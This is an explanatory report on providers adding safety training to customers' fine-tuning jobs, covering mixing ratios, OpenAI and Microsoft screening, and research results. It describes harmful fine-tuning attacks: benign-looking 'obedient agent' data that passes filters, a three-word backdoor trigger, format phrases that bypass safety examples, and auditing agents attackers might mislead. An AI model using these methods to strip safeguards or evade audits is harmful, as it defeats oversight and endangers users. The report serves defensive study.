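# Should AI providers add their own safety training to customers' fine-tuning jobs?

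## How fine-tuning services work and where a provider can add its own objective

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. An insurer might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand of its own claim letters so that it drafts new ones in the same form. The companies that own the best-known models mostly keep the weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) to themselves, and several of them sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer, usually a business or a developer, supplies the data. The provider trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights, and the customer's application accesses the finished model over the internet. The people who use that application are the end users. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford University's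 AI institute, Stanford HAI, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customization or had announced plans to.

Because the provider runs the training, it can add its own objective to a customer's job. An injected objective is anything the provider adds that pushes the model towards the provider's aims, such as safety examples, a penalty or an extra reward. Someone could support adding one but oppose doing so without telling the customer.

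OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft, by contrast, has extended training on two older OpenAI models for current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its Foundry blog. The post mentions hundreds of customers who had used tuned versions.

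### One job, from upload to deployment

A fine-tuning job starts with a file of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a format in which each line holds one conversation, ending with the answer the customer wants the model to give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and a training method, and can set a few options, such as the number of epochs (full passes through the data). The customer then waits minutes or hours for the job to finish.

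The data is the first place where the provider can act, because the provider holds the customer's file before training begins and can add safety examples to it. A safety example typically pairs a harmful request with a refusal. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes two published variants of this approach. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's file, while Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data during training and limits how far the weights can drift.

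In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the file. It reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired answer. The loss measures how badly the model did. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss.

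The provider can change this loss without changing the file. One option is a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Another is the *Antibody* method, which gives less weight to customer examples that look harmful, so the model learns less from them. This part of the method adds no examples.

Services often train only a small add-on to the weights, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Microsoft's guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names the technique, and *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes it as typical of commercial services. Suppose one layer of the model has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers. LoRA freezes that grid and learns a correction to it, built by multiplying two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000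 numbers. The correction takes little compute to train and is easy to store apart from the base model.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of giving it example answers to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a loop in which the model produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI offered this for one model, o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Microsoft lists it for o4-mini and, in private preview, for GPT-5. OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. One grader checks whether the verdict (yes, no or needs review) matches the reference, a second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

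A provider could add its own term to that formula, making the reward, for example, the customer's score plus 0.2 times a safety score. An answer with a customer score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0 would then earn 0.9, while one with a customer score of 0.8 and a safety score of 1 would earn 1.0, so training would favor the second. The formulas that OpenAI's *Graders* guide allows can also take the minimum of several scores. If one of them were a safety score, a failing safety score would cap the reward however well the answer did the customer's task.

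When training ends, only the provider has the finished weights, and it can edit them before release. Nguyen and colleagues list methods that project a LoRA correction onto a "safe" subset of directions, blend the tuned model with the original, or delete weights that seem to cause harmful output. When an OpenAI job is complete, the customer gets a model name to call, the number of tokens trained on, the settings used and some measures of loss or accuracy.

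After deployment, the provider can still put safety instructions in front of the customer's text, because every request passes through its servers. PTST, one of the methods Nguyen and colleagues list, uses an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) during training and a safety prompt when the model is in use. Neither adding a safety prompt nor editing the finished weights is strictly part of training, but the difference may not matter much to a customer who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

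### The mixed objective

Adding examples to the data and adding a term to the loss come to nearly the same thing. The general form is:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The task loss is the average loss over the customer's examples, and the safety loss is the average over the provider's. The provider chooses λ (lambda), the weight of the safety loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 the job minimizes only the task loss, as the customer ordered, and at λ = 1 the two losses count equally.

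Now suppose the provider leaves the loss function alone and only adds examples, so that a share *f* of all training examples comes from the safety data. This share is the mixing ratio. The average loss over the combined file is:

(1 − f) × task loss + f × safety loss = (1 − f) × [task loss + f/(1 − f) × safety loss]

The factor (1 − f) multiplies everything inside the brackets, so it doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss. Dropping it leaves the mixed objective with λ = f/(1 − f).

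Suppose a customer submits 5,000 examples and the provider adds 250. The file grows to 5,250 examples, so f = 250/5,250, or about 4.8%. Because λ equals the number of added examples divided by the number of the customer's own, it is 250/5,000, or 0.05. The two values are almost equal when the mixing ratio is small, but λ grows faster as the ratio rises. A mixing ratio of 20% gives λ = 0.25, and a ratio of 50% gives λ = 1, which means the provider's objective has the same weight as the customer's.

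This arithmetic weights every example equally, but training programs may not. Nguyen and colleagues define the loss of an example as a sum over its tokens, so a long answer counts for more than a short one, and refusals tend to be short. If the customer's answers average 200 tokens and the provider's refusals average 20, the 250 refusals contribute 5,000 tokens against the customer's million. The weight measured in tokens is then 0.005, a tenth of the figure above. A provider that told its customer "we added about 5%" would need to say whether it meant examples or tokens.

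The added data's effect on the model also changes during training, even when λ is fixed. A model that already refuses harmful requests has a fairly low safety loss at the start, so the added examples change little. They have more effect once the customer's data begins to weaken the refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, shows this weakening in a model trained without protection. The more harmful data the customer's file contained, the higher the tuned model's loss on the original safety examples.

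### Why the question arises

Before releasing a model to customers, providers train it to refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues point out that if a provider runs a customer's fine-tuning job without repeating this expensive training, it is implicitly assuming that the refusals will survive. In 2023 it became clear that refusals often do not survive fine-tuning.

For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. They fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate in the table is the share of responses that scored 5.

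| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The fine-tuning job with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. They gave the model a new identity that puts following instructions first, and trained it to begin its answers by eagerly promising to obey. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers like those an ordinary customer might upload, did much less damage than the attacks but still raised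 GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate more than fivefold.

Harmful fine-tuning, which weakens a model's safeguards, can be deliberate or accidental. Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common, with customers collecting data that contains harmful material they cannot or do not filter out. They also describe a customer who deliberately poisons a model to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students, trusts the original safeguards, and does not notice that they are gone. Training on bad examples in a narrow topic can also cause bad behavior far outside that topic, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

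These numbers come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI scheduled the last of those models for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so the numbers don't directly measure how a current model would fare. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested more recent open models and again found that purely harmless samples can compromise safety in models trained to follow instructions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless samples were enough to severely damage a model's safety.

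Researchers are still studying why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reviews some work suggesting that the safety training was brittle from the start. *DataShield* (2026) proposes more specifically that the tuned model recognizes harmful requests as well as before but has become more willing to comply with requests of any kind. If that is right, a provider would only have to preserve the model's habit of refusing, not teach it again what is harmful. That seems a smaller job, and a modest number of examples might be enough.

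The damage varies, however. Huang and colleagues found that tuning a Llama-2 model only on SST2, a set of short texts labeled by sentiment, hardly changed its harmfulness. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage on a given dataset. A provider that adds safety examples to every job will therefore add them to many jobs that did not need them, and those customers may get worse task performance or more overrefusal (refusing legitimate requests) for little benefit.

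### Adding an objective or only checking

A provider can respond to all this without changing the training, by screening the customer's data before the job and testing the model after it. If a check fails, the provider can reject the file or decline to deploy the model. A customer whose job passes gets the training it ordered. Deleting suspicious lines and training on the rest is a borderline case, because the provider adds no aim of its own but trains the model on a different file from the one the customer sent.

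Qi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that checks are enough. Their obedient-agent data passed every filter they tried, and Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing for a filter to catch. Testing the finished model should catch the accidental damage that datasets like these two cause, but a deliberate attacker can evade it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when three nonsense words followed the request. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% when the three words were added.

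Huang and colleagues proposed that providers of closed models mix "mandatory safety data" into customers' fine-tuning jobs. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Both results were still well short of the original model's safety, so this early version of the idea only reduced the problem. The approach is attractive partly because mixing in a small amount of data is cheap. A provider could instead repeat its full safety training after each job, but Huang and colleagues say this is not usual because of the cost of doing it for every request and the risk of undoing what the customer paid for.

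### Three levels of openness

Huang and colleagues judge a defense by whether the tuned model stays harmless and whether it does the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense. A defense can score the same on both measures whether it is secret or fully disclosed, so experiments of this kind cannot settle how much the customer should know.

In the earlier example, a provider adds 250 examples to a customer's 5,000. If the provider doesn't tell the customer and the model later refuses a legitimate question, the customer will probably look for the fault in its own data. With general notice, the provider states in its terms or documentation that it may add safety data to fine-tuning jobs. The customer then knows of a possible cause, but not whether it applies to this job or how strongly. With per-job disclosure, the provider reports that it added 250 examples, 4.8% of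 the total, to this job. The customer can then ask for a comparison run without the additions, lower the ratio if the provider allows it, or switch providers.

A provider that discloses what it adds to each job does not have to publish the examples themselves. There is a case for keeping the text of the 250 examples private, because an attacker who had it could write training data to counteract it. That is a much weaker reason for hiding the examples' existence from an ordinary customer.

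## Screening data and testing models at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft screen the customer's file before training and test the finished model before the customer can use it. This is the main alternative to adding a safety objective to the customer's fine-tuning job.

### How the checks work

When a file fails OpenAI's screening, the customer gets an error message. One customer posted the message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI had rejected the file as unsafe, either because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it would train the model to break them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, but the message doesn't include a limit.

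OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and instructions for illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, but the thresholds are not in OpenAI's guide. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

OpenAI advises customers whose tuned models fail its tests to look in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, for areas where they could add training data. So OpenAI evidently thinks that extra safety examples can repair a tuned model, but it leaves customers to write the examples and add them to the training file.

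The test takes a fair amount of time. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada reproduce the log of one job in which OpenAI trained a model for about 42 minutes and then tested it for 13 before enabling it. OpenAI also checks models after deployment. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Fraser and colleagues encountered this monitoring partway through their own safety tests, when OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because 10 of their test questions dealt with promoting political beliefs. They could not resolve the issue before their deadline, so they dropped those questions.

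Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform, and runs its own checks. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the types of harm. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it produces the same four types of content. If it does so too often, the model cannot be deployed. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails at either stage.

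Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, and their own content-filter settings do not affect them. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a workspace private to the customer, does not store the training data for it, and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's data, but it also means there is no stored score to show how narrowly a model failed.

### Whether the companies also add safety training

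A company could run all these checks and still add safety examples to the customer's data. OpenAI does not mention doing so in its supervised fine-tuning guide, its 2024 announcement, or *Model optimization*, its overview of tuning methods. Microsoft does not mention it on its page about the checks. Amazon, by contrast, describes safety data that customers of its Nova Forge service can see and adjust. These omissions don't show whether OpenAI or Microsoft adds safety examples, because a company that adds none has little reason to say so, and one that wanted to add them silently would not write about it.

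Fraser and colleagues found a hint that OpenAI may do more than it describes. In mid-2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on the harmless Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and measured the share it fulfilled. GPT-4o mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after tuning than before, whereas the open models they tuned on the same data all became more harmful. The GPT-4o mini result held on average across five versions tuned on Alpaca, although the scores varied widely.

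Fraser and colleagues took this to mean that OpenAI had built in safeguards that act either during training or when the model is in use. They called such steps "appropriate and responsible," but noted that because they could not see the safeguards, they could say little about how fine-tuning itself had changed the model. A customer trying to learn why a tuned model behaves as it does would have the same difficulty.

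The result is suggestive but far from proof. Added safety examples would explain it, but so would a filter on the finished model's answers or a gentler training method. The tuned GPT-4o mini also produced some threats and crude insults that the original model never did, which a strict filter would probably have blocked.

Other fine-tuning jobs on the same service had worse results. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on eight datasets that attackers might use, and all eight attacks worked. They also found slightly weakened safeguards in some models they fine-tuned on harmless data. If OpenAI was adding safety training to these jobs, that training was too weak to stop a deliberate attack.

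### What the checks cost customers

Posts on the two companies' forums give some idea of how the checks go wrong. They cannot show how often this happens, because people mostly post when they have a complaint and outsiders cannot inspect their files. Several threads are also undated. But the complaints are very similar.

The longest of these threads, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, begins with an academic who was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using data that contained some crude language. OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5 but now rejected the file. Its support staff suggested removing the problematic examples and checking the rest with the Moderation API, OpenAI's public tool for scoring harmful text. The academic replied that dropping data would make the tuned model useless for comparison with earlier ones, then tried a public research dataset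 of tweets and got the same error.

Others in the thread had tried the public tool without success. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that it flagged, but OpenAI still did not accept the file. Another reported that the tool flagged some examples OpenAI had earlier accepted. Because OpenAI did not identify the offending lines, some customers split their files and submitted the pieces one by one to see which would fail. One of them had waited about three weeks for an answer to their emails, and another had waited about a month.

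The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had set the public tool to an extremely sensitive threshold of 0.001, and it still flagged nothing. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asks whether OpenAI uses a stricter filter for fine-tuning or adds up the risk across a whole file. The thread contains no answer from OpenAI. Azure customers had the same problem. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes using OpenAI's tool to clean a file that included data from films and television shows. Microsoft rejected the file again for violence, without saying which rows were responsible.

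OpenAI's screening of training files accepts some data that its public tool flags and rejects some that the tool passes. Egler and colleagues ran the public tool on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a musing on what death is. OpenAI's service still trained a GPT-4o model on that dataset.

Neither company explains on these pages why it doesn't name the offending lines, but one reason may be that an attacker who knew which lines had failed could keep revising the file until it passed. This secrecy is hardest on people whose legitimate work involves offensive text, such as researchers of political speech or developers of moderation software. One customer in the long thread said the screening made it effectively impossible to fine-tune a model on moderation examples.

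Models also fail the test that follows training, sometimes for no reason the customer can find. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analyzing it. When a model failed OpenAI's safety test, the customer reran the job on an earlier dataset that had passed, with the same random seed and settings, and the resulting model failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the fault was in the test rather than the data.

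In other cases, customers could not use their finished models because part of the test, named refusals_v3, had stopped with an error. Several customers reported this in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*. OpenAI again announced a fix without explaining it, and at least one customer still had the problem afterwards. A customer reported the same fault in February 2026, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Another reported it in May 2026 after three runs on two base models, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*.

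Unlike a customer whose job contains a silently injected objective, all these customers at least knew that the provider had stepped in.

### How repeatable a safety test is

Even a test that runs properly can give different results for the same job. Fraser and colleagues measured this on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They tuned each one on Alpaca and on Dolly for five epochs, and repeated every run five times with a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Tuning raised the harmfulness score every time, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests.

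A model's score also changed when it was tested again, and the scores of tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals. One tuned Llama model was twice given the same request for an attack on Asian students. It produced a scolding for the user in one answer and a string of xenophobic remarks in the other. The Llama models' average score also rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each word is chosen. The automatic judge's scores for the answers do not always match people's.

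This matters for any provider that uses a pass threshold. Suppose a provider gives a model 100 unsafe prompts in each of 13 categories and blocks it if more than five answers fail in any category. A model that fails 3% of the time in every category has a 92% chance of passing any one of them, if its answers are independent. Its chance of passing all 13 is 0.92 to the 13th power, or about one in three. The provider would therefore block a model that meets its standard about two times out of three, and the same model might well pass a second test.

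These numbers are invented, since OpenAI does not say how many prompts it uses or where it sets its limits. But more measurement would make the results more reliable whatever the real numbers are. With 1,000 prompts per category and the same 5% limit, the same model would pass more than 99% of the time. Fraser and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their measurements, and providers could do the same. In the job whose log they reproduce, the test took less than a third as long as the training, so retesting a borderline model would take much less time than making the customer start over.

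The GPT-4.1 mini customer had kept the same seed, so a different seed can't explain the failure. The cause could be a borderline score or a change at OpenAI, and the reply in the thread makes a change at OpenAI more likely.

### An agent that audits the whole job

The failures so far mostly hurt honest customers. The checks also miss dishonest ones, because data that looks harmless item by item can pass them and still produce a harmful model. Egler and colleagues designed their eight attacks to work this way. The public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets, and the examples it did flag were harmless ones from the HelpSteer data.

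Their proposed remedy is an auditing agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with no special training. The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, question the original and tuned models side by side, and run short programs. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts, or adapt that test to what it had found in the data.

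The agent's main advantage over a fixed test is that it can adapt. It can infer from the data what the customer seems to be teaching the model, then ask the tuned model questions designed to bring out that behavior. The original model serves as a control, so if only the tuned model gives a harmful answer, the training is the likely cause.

Egler and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of the eight attacks and each of five jobs with harmless data. The table shows the share of audits of attacks in which the agent's score was high enough to count as a detection. Each column uses a different limit on false positives, which are alarms about harmless jobs.

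| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The method in the top row comes closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft describe doing after training. At a 1% false-positive rate, an agent with all the tools caught 56.2% of attacks, compared with 19.4% for that method. The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, and did worst on a dataset with no visible hint of its purpose.

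However, the 56.2% figure is fragile. The five harmless jobs had 20 audits each, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. If no false alarms are allowed, the detection rate for the same set of tools drops to 6.2%. Five datasets are also far too few to represent a provider's real customers. Egler and colleagues did better when no false alarms were allowed by having 10 agents audit each job separately and an eleventh review their findings. Using only the training data and questions to the two models, the agents caught 49.4% of the attacks.

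Even if the false-alarm rate really is 1%, roughly 95% of the customers the agent flags could be innocent. If a provider handles 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks, the agent would catch about 56 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A provider could reasonably use such a score to decide which jobs a person should review, but using it to block jobs automatically would produce many more complaints of the kind that already fill the forums.

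At least one alarm about harmless data was warranted, though. The agent flagged a model that Egler and colleagues had tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. That model sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. The agent also gave high scores to a job about proteins and disease, treating the data as false medical information. Egler and colleagues count both as false positives because nobody intended any harm, but a provider that cares about the safety of the finished model would want to know only about the Kashmiri one.

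Cost is unlikely to keep providers from running these audits. An audit that used only the training data and questions to the models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. The full set of tools cost more. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better. But Egler and colleagues expect some attackers to write data that confuses or misleads the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that the agent is not ready for providers to use, since attackers could still often get past it. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions such an audit when describing its checks.

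### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. OpenAI says it closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 stopped taking jobs from organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027.

Customers' existing tuned models will not last much longer. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that the models going offline that day included GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions follow on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last possible day may therefore be able to use it for eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a retired model running by paying for dedicated capacity, and invites them to ask its sales team.

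OpenAI gave customers a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," so it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The quoted passages contain no safety reason, and there is no good basis for assuming a hidden one.

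Whatever the motive, closing the service is one answer to harmful fine-tuning, because nobody can then use it to remove a model's safeguards. The provider also no longer has to decide what to add to customers' jobs or what to disclose. But honest customers lose the service too. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one of them asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Some customers will move to open models, and the closure could make their fine-tuning less safe, because they can tune those models on their own machines with no provider to screen the data or test the result.

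Others can still buy fine-tuning as a service. Sawers notes that Google offers it for its Gemini models, and that Anthropic's Claude can be tuned through Amazon. Microsoft was still expanding its service in April 2026, when it announced cheaper training for o4-mini in more than 13 regions and a wider choice of models to score answers in reinforcement fine-tuning (Microsoft, 2026). In late 2025, it had also added open models from several developers, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

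Microsoft will also keep letting customers fine-tune OpenAI's older models after OpenAI has stopped. Under Microsoft's schedule, published by June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the tuned models until October 2027. New customers could start only before Microsoft retired the base models, which it planned to do in October 2026. From January 7, existing Azure customers who still tune these models will have to pass Microsoft's checks rather than OpenAI's.

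## Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

A provider that adds safety examples to a customer's file must decide how many to add and what they should look like. Researchers have studied both questions since 2023, mostly on small open models. The model stays unsafe with too few examples and starts refusing harmless requests with too many.

### How many examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke an AI system into harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal, and then checked the responses by hand. They trained three open models, which had no earlier safety training, on the combined data.

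LLaMA 7B fine-tuned without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, reduced it substantially. The model's general ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

Overrefusal did change. Bianchi and colleagues measured it with 50 prompts from an early version of *XSTest* (2023), a collection of safe prompts that look unsafe. Some use violent words harmlessly, as in shooting a photo, killing weeds or killing time, and others ask absurd questions about discrimination. A person or another model marks which answers are refusals, and the share of refusals is the overrefusal rate. The LLaMA model trained with 2,000 safety examples, 9.1% of its data, was needlessly cautious on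 more than half of the prompts.

*XSTest* attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the model reacts to a word like "kill" rather than to the user's request. With 50 prompts, each answer counts for two percentage points, so this test can detect a large jump but not a small difference between two doses. The usual noise in safety scores adds to this imprecision.

Later studies found the same trade-off. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), each increase in safety data brought a smaller gain in safety than the last and noticeably more refusals of XSTest prompts. Small, carefully selected safety datasets did better. *DataRx* (2026) covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Safer versions of these models generally refused harmless prompts more often.

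The source of the examples also mattered. A few examples from one public safety dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced harmful answers. Adding more examples from another, BeaverTails, made the models less safe, perhaps because many of its "safe" answers are low-quality.

### What the examples teach

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models refused too many harmless requests because the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether adding such prompts helps. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, depending on how the researchers chose the training prompts. It also refused 32–36% of plainly harmless ones.

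Adding one harmless look-alike for each harmful prompt lowered these rates to 30–51% and 14–17%, but raised the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 2–3% to 5–8%. Most customers would accept that trade, though a model that refuses one ordinary request in seven would still be of little use to them.

The wording of the refusals matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock refusal sentence and the reason for refusing. They found that the stock sentences made models rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept the models about as safe. Two providers could therefore both report adding 5% safety data and deliver models with quite different rates of false refusal.

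### Matching the customer's format

Bianchi and colleagues also noticed that safety training does not carry over well from one format to another. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

There can be the same gap between a provider's examples and a customer's. Suppose every customer example begins with a fixed phrase and no safety example does. The model can then fit both sets by refusing harmful requests that lack the phrase and complying with every request that has it. If it learns to do this, an attacker can bypass the safety training just by adding the phrase to a harmful request.

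In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap. Before mixing in the safety data, they gave a second model four of the customer's examples and had it rewrite each safety example in the same style, keeping the content of the safe response. They tested this on datasets with definite correct answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (practical questions about everyday objects).

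They also simulated an attack by rewording these datasets as instructions and adding the "obedient agent" identity that Qi and colleagues used. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any altered dataset. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat at a mixing ratio of 50%. The first three rows show the share of harmful instructions that the model fulfilled after training on the altered data. The last three show its accuracy on the task after training on the unaltered data.

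| | No safety examples | Plain mixing | Format-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HellaSwag attack | 84.4% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, MMLU attack | 51.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers, PIQA attack | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy, ordinary HellaSwag | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy, ordinary MMLU | 55.0% | 53.2% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy, ordinary PIQA | 81.2% | 82.2% | 80.6% |

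The safety examples' format mattered more than their number. In most of the PIQA tests, format-matched examples brought harmful answers below 5% at a mixing ratio of just 1%. Against the attack in the table, plain examples left at least 40% of answers harmful at every ratio up to 50%. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 10,000 instructions asking for lists or for poems. Fifty safety examples fully preserved the model's safety only when their style matched that of the instructions.

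Honest customers would gain much less. After training on the ordinary datasets with no safety examples, Llama-2 fulfilled none of these harmful instructions. Training on short, definite answers evidently does not weaken refusals the way training on Alpaca or Dolly does. A provider that mixed format-matched examples into every such job would lower honest customers' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, mainly to stop a few dishonest customers.

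Mixing in safety examples can also reduce accuracy much more. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service on PIQA questions reworded as instructions, as an honest customer might. Its accuracy was 76.1% without safety examples, 68.9% with format-matched ones and 20.9% with plain ones, at a mixing ratio of only 10%. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model with plain examples had probably stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read. Llama-2 also lost 12 to 18 points on the reworded PIQA questions, though nothing similar happened on HellaSwag or MMLU.

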